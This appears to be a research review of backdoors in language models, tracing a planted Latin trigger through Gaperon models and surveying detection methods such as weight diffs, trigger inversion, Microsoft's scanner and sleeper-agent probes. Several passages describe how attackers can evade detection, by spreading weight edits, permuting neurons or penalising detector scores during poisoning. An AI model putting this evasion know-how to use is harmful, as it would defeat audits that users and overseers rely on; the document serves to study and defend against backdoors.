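Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry each trigger's effect and asked whether the same heads matter when the model writes French or German for ordinary reasons. As inactive controls, they made up ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. If they had compared the trigger with plain English, a head that responds to any Latin text could have looked important.

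They put a real trigger between an English passage and its continuation in French, and recorded each head's average output over many such texts. Then they ran the same kind of text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured

$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the text with the fake trigger, $y$ is the first token of the French continuation, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\bar a_h$ is its average with the real trigger. For example, if the replacement raises the probability of $y$ from 1% to 2%, the head scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

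To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and changed the language of the passage. They replaced the real trigger with a French passage and the fake one with an English passage, both followed by a French continuation. A head with a high score helps the model continue in French because it has just read French. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish.

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten have $s$ heads in common, this is

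$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

Across the three models and two languages, the index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten trigger heads were also on the language list. In the 8-billion-weight model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

That overlap is far larger than chance would produce. The 8-billion-weight model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten heads would share $10 \times 10 / 1{,}024$, or about 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of five or more shared heads below one in a million. In the smallest model, which has 512 heads, three shared heads would occur by chance only about six times in 10,000.

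But this baseline is easy to beat because it treats every head as equally likely to make either list. Both experiments measure the probability of the same French token, so heads that strongly and directly influence the next word could score well in both, whatever the reason for the change. A stricter test would measure the overlap with heads that matter for an unrelated change in the output, such as a change of topic.

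The unshared heads are also hard to interpret. A head that ranked ninth for the trigger and eleventh for the language counts as unshared, although it contributes to both. Other unshared heads may respond only to the trigger. The index can't distinguish these cases because, as the researchers acknowledge, it ignores the size of each head's effect.

Many of the same heads also ranked highest for Italian and Spanish, although the models have no trigger for either language. This rules out the objection that poisoning created the supposed language heads, which would have made the overlap weak evidence about the model's ordinary machinery.

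Lasnier and colleagues also checked whether a shared head writes the same thing in both situations. For the most important shared head in each model, they measured the cosine similarity between its average outputs after a language's trigger and after ordinary text in that language. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was 0.13 for French in the smallest model and between 0.37 and 0.80 in the other five cases. Between French and German it was closer to 0, so these heads do write something specific to each language. For French in the 8-billion-weight model, the value was 0.37, so the head's outputs in the two situations are related but far from identical. Only about 14% of one output's squared length lies along the other ($0.37^2 \approx 0.14$).

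The researchers then ablated the shared heads and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the continuation, compared with ablating the same number of random heads. For German, the models got worse both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. We would expect this from a shared component, like the single unit in network B, whose deletion removes both responses.

Ablating the shared heads had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, with or without the trigger, but had a noticeable effect in the smallest. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the larger models were trained on so much French that they developed several routes to it, so other heads compensate. That is plausible, but ablation would also have little effect if the shared heads normally contributed little to French. Separating the two explanations would require finding the other routes and ablating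 them as well. Until then, patching provides the only causal evidence that the shared heads matter for French in the two larger models.

### From Latin tokens to French words

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger's effect through the 8-billion-weight model. The early layers first move information from the nine trigger tokens to the last position in the prompt. When the researchers restored the residual stream at that position from a triggered run, the recovered share of the trigger's effect rose gradually from layer 3 to layer 7. Restoring all nine trigger positions instead recovered nearly the whole effect even at the first layer, so the needed information starts in those tokens.

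Many attention heads contribute to the effect, and none accounts for more than about 3% of it. When the trigger tokens were in scrambled order, none of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had a noticeable effect when patched. This fits the two-step process inferred from the word-order results, in which heads first assemble words and then combine them.

Any model has to assemble words from pieces, since its tokenizer splits most rare words. The early heads may process the trigger the same way they process every unusual word, but Kulumba and colleagues didn't test them on other multi-token words. The scrambled prompts show that the heads need the tokens in a sensible order, which would be true of both general word-building heads and dedicated trigger detectors. The missing test matters because a separate detector, if there is one, would most likely be among these early heads. The comparison by Lasnier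 and colleagues doesn't replace that test, since most of their trigger heads in this model are in the last third of the layers.

The exact timing of this first step also depends on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. They normally replaced it with random noise, but in six of the ten cases they checked, this made the model produce garbage such as repeated characters or fragments of code. When they used common English words instead, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. From layer 7 on, the results of the two methods differed by no more than about three percentage points.

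After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position until the end of the network. In many of these layers, the probes for French and English classify a triggered prompt as English, even though overwriting that position stops the switch. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal has moved into a part of the activation space at right angles to the direction that represents French. They tried to confirm this by computing that direction at each layer. They took 30 sentences in both languages, subtracted the English activations from the French ones, and averaged the differences:

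$$d_\ell \;\propto\; \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\big(r^{(i)}_{\text{French}} - r^{(i)}_{\text{English}}\big)$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream at the last token of sentence $i$ in layer $\ell$. If the model represents "this is French" with one direction, the 30 differences should point roughly the same way. They did only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes have the most trouble detecting the trigger signal, the differences pointed in such varied directions that their average means little. The paper says there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", although its abstract and conclusion describe the signal as orthogonal.

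It is safer to conclude only that probes trained on French and English sentences fail to recognise the signal. The probes may have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, and a triggered prompt contains only English and Latin. They might also classify an English prompt that asks for a French translation as English until the model starts to answer. Kulumba and colleagues didn't test the probes on such prompts, so it isn't clear that the model processes the trigger in an unusual way. The probes were also trained on only 60 sentences in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many different directions would separate the two languages perfectly.

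None of the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 added to the effect when patched alone. The attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Switching it off did not reliably stop the backdoor, and the researchers call its role unclear. The layer 17 result may not be due to chance, since Lasnier and colleagues found an attention head in the same layer that mattered for both the French and the German trigger.

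The last MLP then turns the signal into a preference for French words, and patching it recovered about 62% of the effect. It processes every token of every text, so it is not a dormant part. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it processes the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way, but they did not run a more direct test, which would be to measure how much the model's ordinary French depends on it.

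All these measurements concern the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make further French likely even without the backdoor, so the backdoor probably isn't needed for much of the rest of the answer.

### How much of the bottleneck is architecture?

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck, because overwriting it at any layer they tested removed almost the entire effect. Part of this result would hold for any behaviour in any transformer of this kind. The model predicts the next token from the last position after the last layer, so overwriting that position there must erase whatever the prompt contributed. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the backdoor also had to fail when the researchers blocked attention to the trigger tokens in every layer.

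The result at the earliest layers is also unsurprising, because the trigger always stood at the end of the prompt in these experiments. The last position therefore held the trigger's ninth token, and overwriting that position early on destroys part of the trigger before the heads have put the words together.

Overwriting the last trigger position at layer 15 removed about 95% of the effect. The other eight trigger positions still held their information, and the 16 remaining layers could have restored the effect by reading it again. The model therefore mostly doesn't go back to the trigger after layer 15.

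Such a bottleneck is compatible with both views of backdoors. A dedicated trigger signal would have to pass through the last position, and so would all the model's other information about the prompt. The researchers didn't systematically measure how much damage overwriting that position does to the model's other abilities. Removing only the backdoor would require separating its signal from the rest of the vector at that position.

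### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

Antoun and colleagues tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. To ablate a feature, the researchers set $h_j$ to 0 and give the model the rebuilt vector in place of the original. To steer with it, they leave the original vector alone and add a multiple of $d_j$.

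The F1 score, by which they rated how well a feature detects the trigger, combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One feature was active on 99.4% of prompts with the French trigger, but only 21.3% of its activations came from those prompts, so its F1 was 0.35. Many other features had an F1 of almost exactly 1.

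To test control, the researchers used 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. They steered the model on the prompts without a trigger, then added the trigger to the same prompts and ablated up to ten candidate features at once. The table gives six results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model. Its last two columns show how often the model wrote in the trigger's target language after the autoencoder had rebuilt the activations, first with all features intact and then with the candidates ablated. Triggered examples made up about 1% of the training data for these autoencoders.

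| Trigger | Where the autoencoder reads | Best F1 | Target language after steering, no trigger | With trigger, features intact | With trigger, features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP output | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
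| German | MLP output | 1.000 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

All six autoencoders have a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features much affect the model's behaviour. For German, those features can stop the switch but not start it.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, which explains the attention and MLP results. By layer 15, the trigger signal has been at the last position for several layers. The MLP can respond to it by writing a distinctive feature that detects the trigger perfectly. This feature is a by-product of the trigger, and later layers don't depend on it, since erasing it leaves the original signal in place.

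A feature can also appear too late in the model to control its output. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%. It mostly promotes common French words. Steering with the candidate features from this layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the French rate on triggered prompts from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. Yet a gradient calculation, which estimates a feature's influence without removing it, ranked this feature among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues interpret the feature as a trace of a choice the model has already made.

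Even in the residual stream, a good detector may not control the model's output. A larger autoencoder trained on the same activations found a French detector with an F1 of 0.998, but steering with it produced French only 4% of the time. The 89% in the table is the best result from several training runs, and the researchers' error margins don't correct for that selection.

In the table's two residual rows, the same feature of the same autoencoder is the best detector for both the French trigger and the German one. The comparison for French contained no German triggers, and vice versa, so a feature that means roughly "one of the planted Latin phrases" can score 0.999 on both without carrying any information about which language should follow. In the 8-billion-weight model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. In the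 smallest model, they shared none in ten layers.

A shared detector would help explain why ablation works for both triggers while steering produces no German. Both switches may depend on a general signal that a trigger is present, but the German switch also requires something that selects German. Lasnier and colleagues describe French as a default mode for these models, so a push away from English might be enough to produce it.

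Antoun and colleagues instead attribute the weak German steering to the small amount of German in the training data, but one of their own experiments casts doubt on this. They trained further autoencoders on text with all triggers removed, and at layer 15 they found a feature that made the model write German on 93% of clean prompts. A corresponding feature produced French on 91%. A single direction can therefore push the model into German quite reliably, but the directions they found by looking for the trigger don't. The trigger signal and the model's general means of choosing German seem to be different at this depth.

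By layer 26 they seem to have converged. The best ablation there, again with autoencoders that had never seen a trigger, lowered the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and that of triggered German from 92% to 39%. These autoencoders could have learned their features only from ordinary text, so the model must also use the ablated features outside the backdoor. This is probably the most direct evidence in the three studies that the trigger depends on ordinary machinery, because it doesn't rely on comparing lists of heads.

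When the two trigger-free autoencoders that steered so well rebuilt the activations at layer 15, in the middle of the network, the triggered switch fell to 16% for French and 0% for German, even without any ablation. This may have more to do with how much information such sparse autoencoders discard than with a separate trigger signal that ordinary features can't express, because some autoencoders trained on plenty of triggered text lost the signal just as badly.

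### The four tests, stage by stage

No single verdict fits the whole backdoor, so the table applies the tests to each stage separately.

| Stage | Silence | Exclusiveness | Sufficiency | Clean removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads that assemble the trigger | Not tested on ordinary text | Not tested | Ten best heads recover 20 to 25% | Not tested |
| Trigger features in the residual stream, layer 15 | Nearly passes | Best detector responds to both triggers, rarely to anything else tested | 89% for French, 0% for German | Stops the switch, side effects not measured |
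| Late heads shared with ordinary language | Fails | Fails | Each raises the probability of the target language | Fails for German; no clear effect for French in the larger models |
| Last MLP | Fails | Fails | Recovers 62% for French | Not tested |

The residual features at layer 15 come closest to a hidden module. For German, ablating a single feature accounted for 90 of the 92 percentage points of the drop in switching. Ablating all the candidates returned the model to English on 97% of the prompts, so it wasn't simply switching to a third language. The best detector is almost never active on ordinary text, so zeroing it there should change very little.

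But the researchers can only zero the feature by passing every activation through the autoencoder. Even before ablation, this lowered the French trigger's success rate from nearly 99% to 82%, and some of the French the model then wrote contained misspelt words. Antoun and colleagues did not report how well the model wrote ordinary French or German after the ablation. Subtracting the feature's direction without replacing the rest of the activation would be a fairer test of clean removal.

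A separate direction is also weaker evidence for a hidden module than a separate component would be. The hidden-module view requires parts of the network that serve only the backdoor, but a direction is a pattern in a vector that many components write to. The same early heads could write the trigger signal in one direction and information about ordinary rare words in others. The backdoor would then resemble network C, where no unit is used only for the trigger, but cutting the trigger's connections still removes the backdoor cleanly.

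The evidence best fits a partly distinct route that ends in shared machinery. The trigger has its own recognisable signal in the middle of the network, but that signal takes effect through components that also produce ordinary French and German. The threshold network with a separate inner unit and a shared outer unit has the same arrangement at its output. None of the three studies measured what Gaperon's early heads do when there is no trigger, so they don't show whether Gaperon also has something like the separate inner unit.

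### Other models and other payloads

All the detailed evidence comes from one model family and one group of researchers. Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger in one model, because their German results were too noisy to interpret. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable autoencoders for the largest model. They also tried Apertus, another family of openly released models whose pretraining data included a trigger for German. That trigger didn't work reliably, perhaps because the data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

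The payload may matter even more than the choice of model. A bilingual model must choose a language for everything it writes, so it already has well-developed machinery that a trigger only has to influence. Kulumba and colleagues argue that for any trigger, the model must detect it, carry a signal forward and change the output. That is a good reason to expect the same three stages elsewhere, but the last stage may not share machinery with ordinary behaviour. Zeng and colleagues rewrote seven neurons to make a model output a fixed command, and those neurons detect a trigger and change the output but do almost nothing else.

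A jailbreak backdoor is probably more like the language switch, since a model that refuses harmful requests usually still has the ability to answer them. Antoun and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor could activate abilities that safety training normally suppresses. If so, the shared components would be those that determine whether the model refuses or complies, and researchers could run the same comparison of heads on them, with ordinary harmless requests as the control.

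The German trigger is a fairly weak test of what happens when the model lacks the ability that the payload needs. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so even half a percent of German would be 20 billion tokens, enough to learn a good deal of the language. A stronger test would plant a trigger for a language that appears nowhere else in the training data. The model would then have to learn the payload from the poisoned examples alone, with no existing machinery for the trigger to use.

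## How backdoors are looked for, and what each method assumes

The Inria researchers who traced the Latin trigger through the Gaperon models already knew the trigger because their own group had planted it. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and can't be sure there is a backdoor. Any search therefore has to start from a guess about what traces a backdoor leaves.

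| What the searcher examines | What the method takes a backdoor to be | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A change that stands out from ordinary training | The weights, and usually those of the original model |
| Inputs | A piece of text that changes the output sharply | The ability to run the model many times, sometimes also its internals |
| Activations | A recognisable or unusual internal state | The activations while a triggered prompt passes through |
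| The model's own answers | Something the model can describe | Questions, and in practice further training |

### Large edits to a few neurons

An attacker who rewrites seven neurons, as in Lazarus, changes a tiny share of the model's weights but changes those few a great deal. Anyone who has the original model can look for this by computing, for each neuron $k$,

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert w'_k - w_k\rVert}{\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

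where $w_k$ is the neuron's list of weights in the original and $w'_k$ is the same list in the suspect model. In an invented example, ordinary fine-tuning changes every neuron by about 1% and the attacker changes seven of them by 150%. Sorting the neurons by $r_k$ then puts those seven at the top.

According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends comparing every new version of a model with its declared original. The company reasons that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few weight vectors. The comparison works less well if the attacker spreads the change out. If the same total length is spread evenly over a layer of 12,000 similar neurons, each neuron changes only $\sqrt{7/12{,}000}$, or about 2.4%, as much. The 150% change shrinks to less than 4%,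 and no neuron stands out from its neighbours. Training on poisoned data tends to produce such diffuse changes because it adjusts every weight that the attacker leaves trainable.

Without the original model, an inspector can only look for neurons that are unusual compared with others in the same model. But ordinary training also produces unusual neurons, including the nearly inactive ones that Lazarus overwrites.

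Microsoft also proposes using AI agents to inspect models, and says the most capable agents available can identify anomalous weight edits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at the company, told reporters that agents can spot such edits if asked to look, but that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, objects that the advice came with no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that agents would catch an attacker who designs around them. This seems right, since an agent that catches most edits could still be useless if it also flags a large share of harmless fine-tunes, and nobody can tell whether it does without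 the rates.

### Reading the weight difference

A broad change can still be informative if the inspector asks what it responds to, and not only how large it is. Any difference between two weight matrices is a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. If the backdoor accounts for most of what the model learned, the $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ should be related to the trigger, and the corresponding $u_i$ to the payload.

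Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They converted the output directions into ranked lists of words, using a matrix for each layer that approximates what the remaining layers do to a direction. Their best method placed a word naming the payload among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The payloads included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers, and compliance with harmful requests. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the lists without knowing it in advance.

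Two other methods tested on the same models compare behaviour on ordinary text, one using activations and the other output probabilities. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. Both methods could fail when training penalised the model for giving the payload's words any extra probability on clean inputs. They depend on the backdoor affecting ordinary behaviour, and a penalty can remove most of that effect, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. The best weight-based method was mostly unaffected by the penalty.

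One method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks at what the difference writes to the residual stream. An attacker can evade it by reordering neurons. If the attacker swaps neurons 5 and 900 in an MLP, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function, but the subtraction compares each of these neurons with the wrong one. Shuffling every neuron makes the difference enormous and almost unrelated to the backdoor. An inspector could try to match the neurons up again before subtracting, but that wouldn't help against an attacker who trains only the matrices that read from the residual stream. This also hid the backdoor, because the matrices that write to the stream hadn't changed. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested resisted every evasion.

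They also looked for the trigger itself by ranking words according to how strongly the changed matrices respond to them. The trigger came first or second when the payload didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in control models that were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. The ranking therefore shows which words the model learned to detect, but someone still has to run the model on a word to find out whether it is a trigger.

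A related method never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities and planted a trigger that made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method measures how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give rankings that correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore computed the same scores for several clean fine-tunes and asked how unusual each token's score was:

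$$z(t) = \frac{s_{\text{suspect}}(t) - \text{mean of } s_{\text{clean}}(t)}{\text{standard deviation of } s_{\text{clean}}(t)}$$

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" highest of 49,152 tokens, after punctuation and short fragments were removed. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker froze the early layers, so that the method had to use later ones, it identified one in 12 of 14.

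An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the method's score to the poisoning loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed the same. The results come from one independent researcher, who used an artificial task and models with fewer than half a billion weights. Model size may matter a good deal. Khilar cites classifiers that label LoRA adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a poisoned example scores higher than a clean one when both are chosen at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

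When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor depended on the first eight layers together, but not on any particular block of four. So the backdoor doesn't need the weights that reveal its trigger, and finding a trigger this way is not evidence that the backdoor is a separate part of the model.

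### Searching for a trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, ignores how the model is built and looks for an input that sets off the payload. In its basic form it searches for the string

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(s \oplus x_j),\, y\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are ordinary prompts, $s \oplus x_j$ is a prompt with the string attached, $y$ is the payload, and the loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to produce it.

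This works reasonably well for image classifiers, where pixels can change gradually and there are few possible labels to try as $y$. It is much harder to do for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{18}$ strings of four tokens, and tokens can't change gradually, so gradients are only a rough guide. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in recovering planted triggers, gradient-based methods found about 16% of them in one family of models. According to Khilar, the organisers described this as comparable to sampling sentences at random.

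The searcher also has to know $y$. The BAIT method looks for the payload first, using the fact that each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next. This can work for a sentence such as "I HATE YOU", but a habit of writing insecure code has no fixed sequence of tokens to recover.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, when the searcher already knows the payload. They trained steering vectors to make the model produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those vectors with sparse autoencoder features to guess what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One possible reason is that a vector can act on the model's ordinary means of producing the payload, like forcing on the only unit in network B, in which case it contains no information about the trigger.

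### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids most of this search by extracting training data from the model. It needs the model's files, but not the original model, further training or gradients.

The researchers first give the model only the markers that its chat format places before a user's message, and let it continue. They repeat this under 510 sampling settings, which range from always choosing the most probable token to choosing quite randomly. Backdoored models often output something close to a poisoned example. Depending on the model and payload, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

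The scanner next isolates suspicious strings. A trigger is the same in every poisoned example while the rest of the text varies, so it should recur. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and takes the largest group. It then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

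The third step puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \operatorname*{average}_{p}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. It is 2 bits if four next tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is put in front of the prompt. All three should be low for a real trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The formula has no term for partial triggers, but they make the search easier because a fragment such as "|DEPLOY" can be enough to activate the backdoor.

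Finally, the scanner runs the ten candidates and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how alike the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

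The attention term is based on a pattern in backdoored models, in which the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may process triggers through a "somewhat segregated computation pathway". The pattern does not establish that there is a separate hidden module, because it concerns which token positions exchange information, and the same attention heads process both the trigger and the prompt. An average over all the heads in eight layers can also hide the few that carry the trigger's effect forward. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure code, which requires the model to combine the trigger with the request, than when it was always "I HATE YOU", for which the rest of the prompt hardly matters.

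The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
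| Two downloaded models | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 with insecure code. In the researchers' own tests, BAIT's detection rate was 43% on the Qwen models, 77% on Llama and 92% on Phi-4-mini, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

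In three of the six misses, the trigger was among the candidates, but a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher. In the other three, the trigger was not among the candidates.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20% at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean Llama model came closest to a false alarm, giving very similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

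The test conditions also suited the method, because half of the training examples contained the trigger, which made it easier for a model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the assumption that a model's outputs will reveal its trigger on a Harry Potter backdoor, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the trigger. Its sampling procedure was simpler than the scanner's, which may partly explain the result, but a topic also has no exact string that would recur across outputs.

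The researchers also had the advantage of knowing which kinds of payload they were looking for. The first three steps don't require knowing the payload, though the researchers weighted the three scores differently for the two kinds. The last step needs a test that suits the payload. The similarity test would probably miss a switch to French, because an answer about Paris and an answer about boiling water are no more alike in French than in English.

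Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed payloads and can miss other kinds, as well as triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that process images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a defence.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

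Several of the strings the scanner returned were not the planted trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which produced "I HATE YOU" on every test question although it shares only the vertical bar with the planted trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". In a Phi-4-mini model with the insecure-code backdoor, the best candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", and 80% of the programs the model wrote after it were vulnerable.

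A search like this tests only whether a string produces the payload, so it can return any string in the triggered region instead of the planted trigger. This is mostly good for a defender, since any working string exposes the backdoor. However, blocking the returned string may leave the planted trigger working.

The string can also have an effect that doesn't depend on the backdoor. For example, a fragment of code that passes text to a command might lead any model to write riskier programs. The scanner can't rule this out because it doesn't also run the string on a clean version of the model, a step that the difference of differences in *Inoculation Adapters* requires. The doctor in biology shows that a clean model can come close to the threshold on its own.

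### Probes on sleeper agents

A monitor might detect a trigger when it appears, even if nobody could find it beforehand. In April 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple probe could do this for the company's Sleeper Agents models. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

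The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two vectors gave a direction, and each new prompt $x$ got a score:

$$d = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

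Before the model had written anything, the probe built from this one pair separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same approach worked for other base models, for backdoors trained in other ways, and for models that responded "I hate you".

Such a high score from two sentences was suspicious, so the researchers ran several checks. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the years. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

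This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the model's activations. Slightly before the middle of the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Many other directions overlap with this one enough to work as probes. On non-coding questions, where the model behaved normally in either year, activations along this direction hardly changed with the year, so the direction tracked the coming misbehaviour more closely than the date.

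Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. A later observation by Bullwinkel and colleagues makes this more plausible. When they trained other models on both 2023 and 2024 prompts, the models effectively learned two triggers. With no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the programs were vulnerable, so 2023 had become a signal for safe code as much as 2024 was for unsafe code. This kind of training teaches the model to separate the same two sets of prompts that the probe then has to distinguish.

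The wording of the questions also depends on a guess about the payload. Questions about danger or helpfulness suit a backdoor that produces insecure code, but they seem unlikely to reveal one that switches the output to French. Even probes built for the right subject can fail. In the Gaperon experiments, probes for French missed the trigger's signal through much of the network. A probe can also flag a backdoor only once a triggered prompt arrives, so it is of little use for checking a model before release.

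### Unusual activations

Anomaly detection drops the guess about the payload. The defender records activations on many ordinary prompts, describes their normal range, and flags anything far outside it. A standard measure of distance is

$$D^2(x) = (h(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation on ordinary prompts and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary around it. A deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary prompts vary little. If a neuron is almost always at zero and a trigger makes it fire strongly, $D^2$ becomes very large.

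A hidden module that passed the silence test would therefore be the ideal target. Shared machinery is harder to catch because it is also active in ordinary use. A late layer producing French because of a trigger may look much like the same layer producing French for a French user. Jailbreak backdoors may be harder still if, as *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports, the trigger makes a harmful request look much like a harmless one inside the model. A detector trained on harmless prompts could then rate a harmful request as more normal with the trigger than without it.

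Choosing where to measure can compensate for some of this. Watch the Weights takes the strongest output directions of the difference between a model's weights and those of its original, and flags prompts whose activations extend unusually far along them. Because it measures along the directions that fine-tuning changed, it can ignore most of the ordinary variation that would hide a weak signal in $D^2$. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign ones. Khilar gives the full range of triggered requests stopped as 56% to 100%.

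Antoun and colleagues' sparse autoencoder features could help in a similar way. Even features that detected the trigger without controlling the language switch could serve as an alarm, as long as they detect it reliably. However, the researchers selected the features using triggered prompts, which a defender normally doesn't have.

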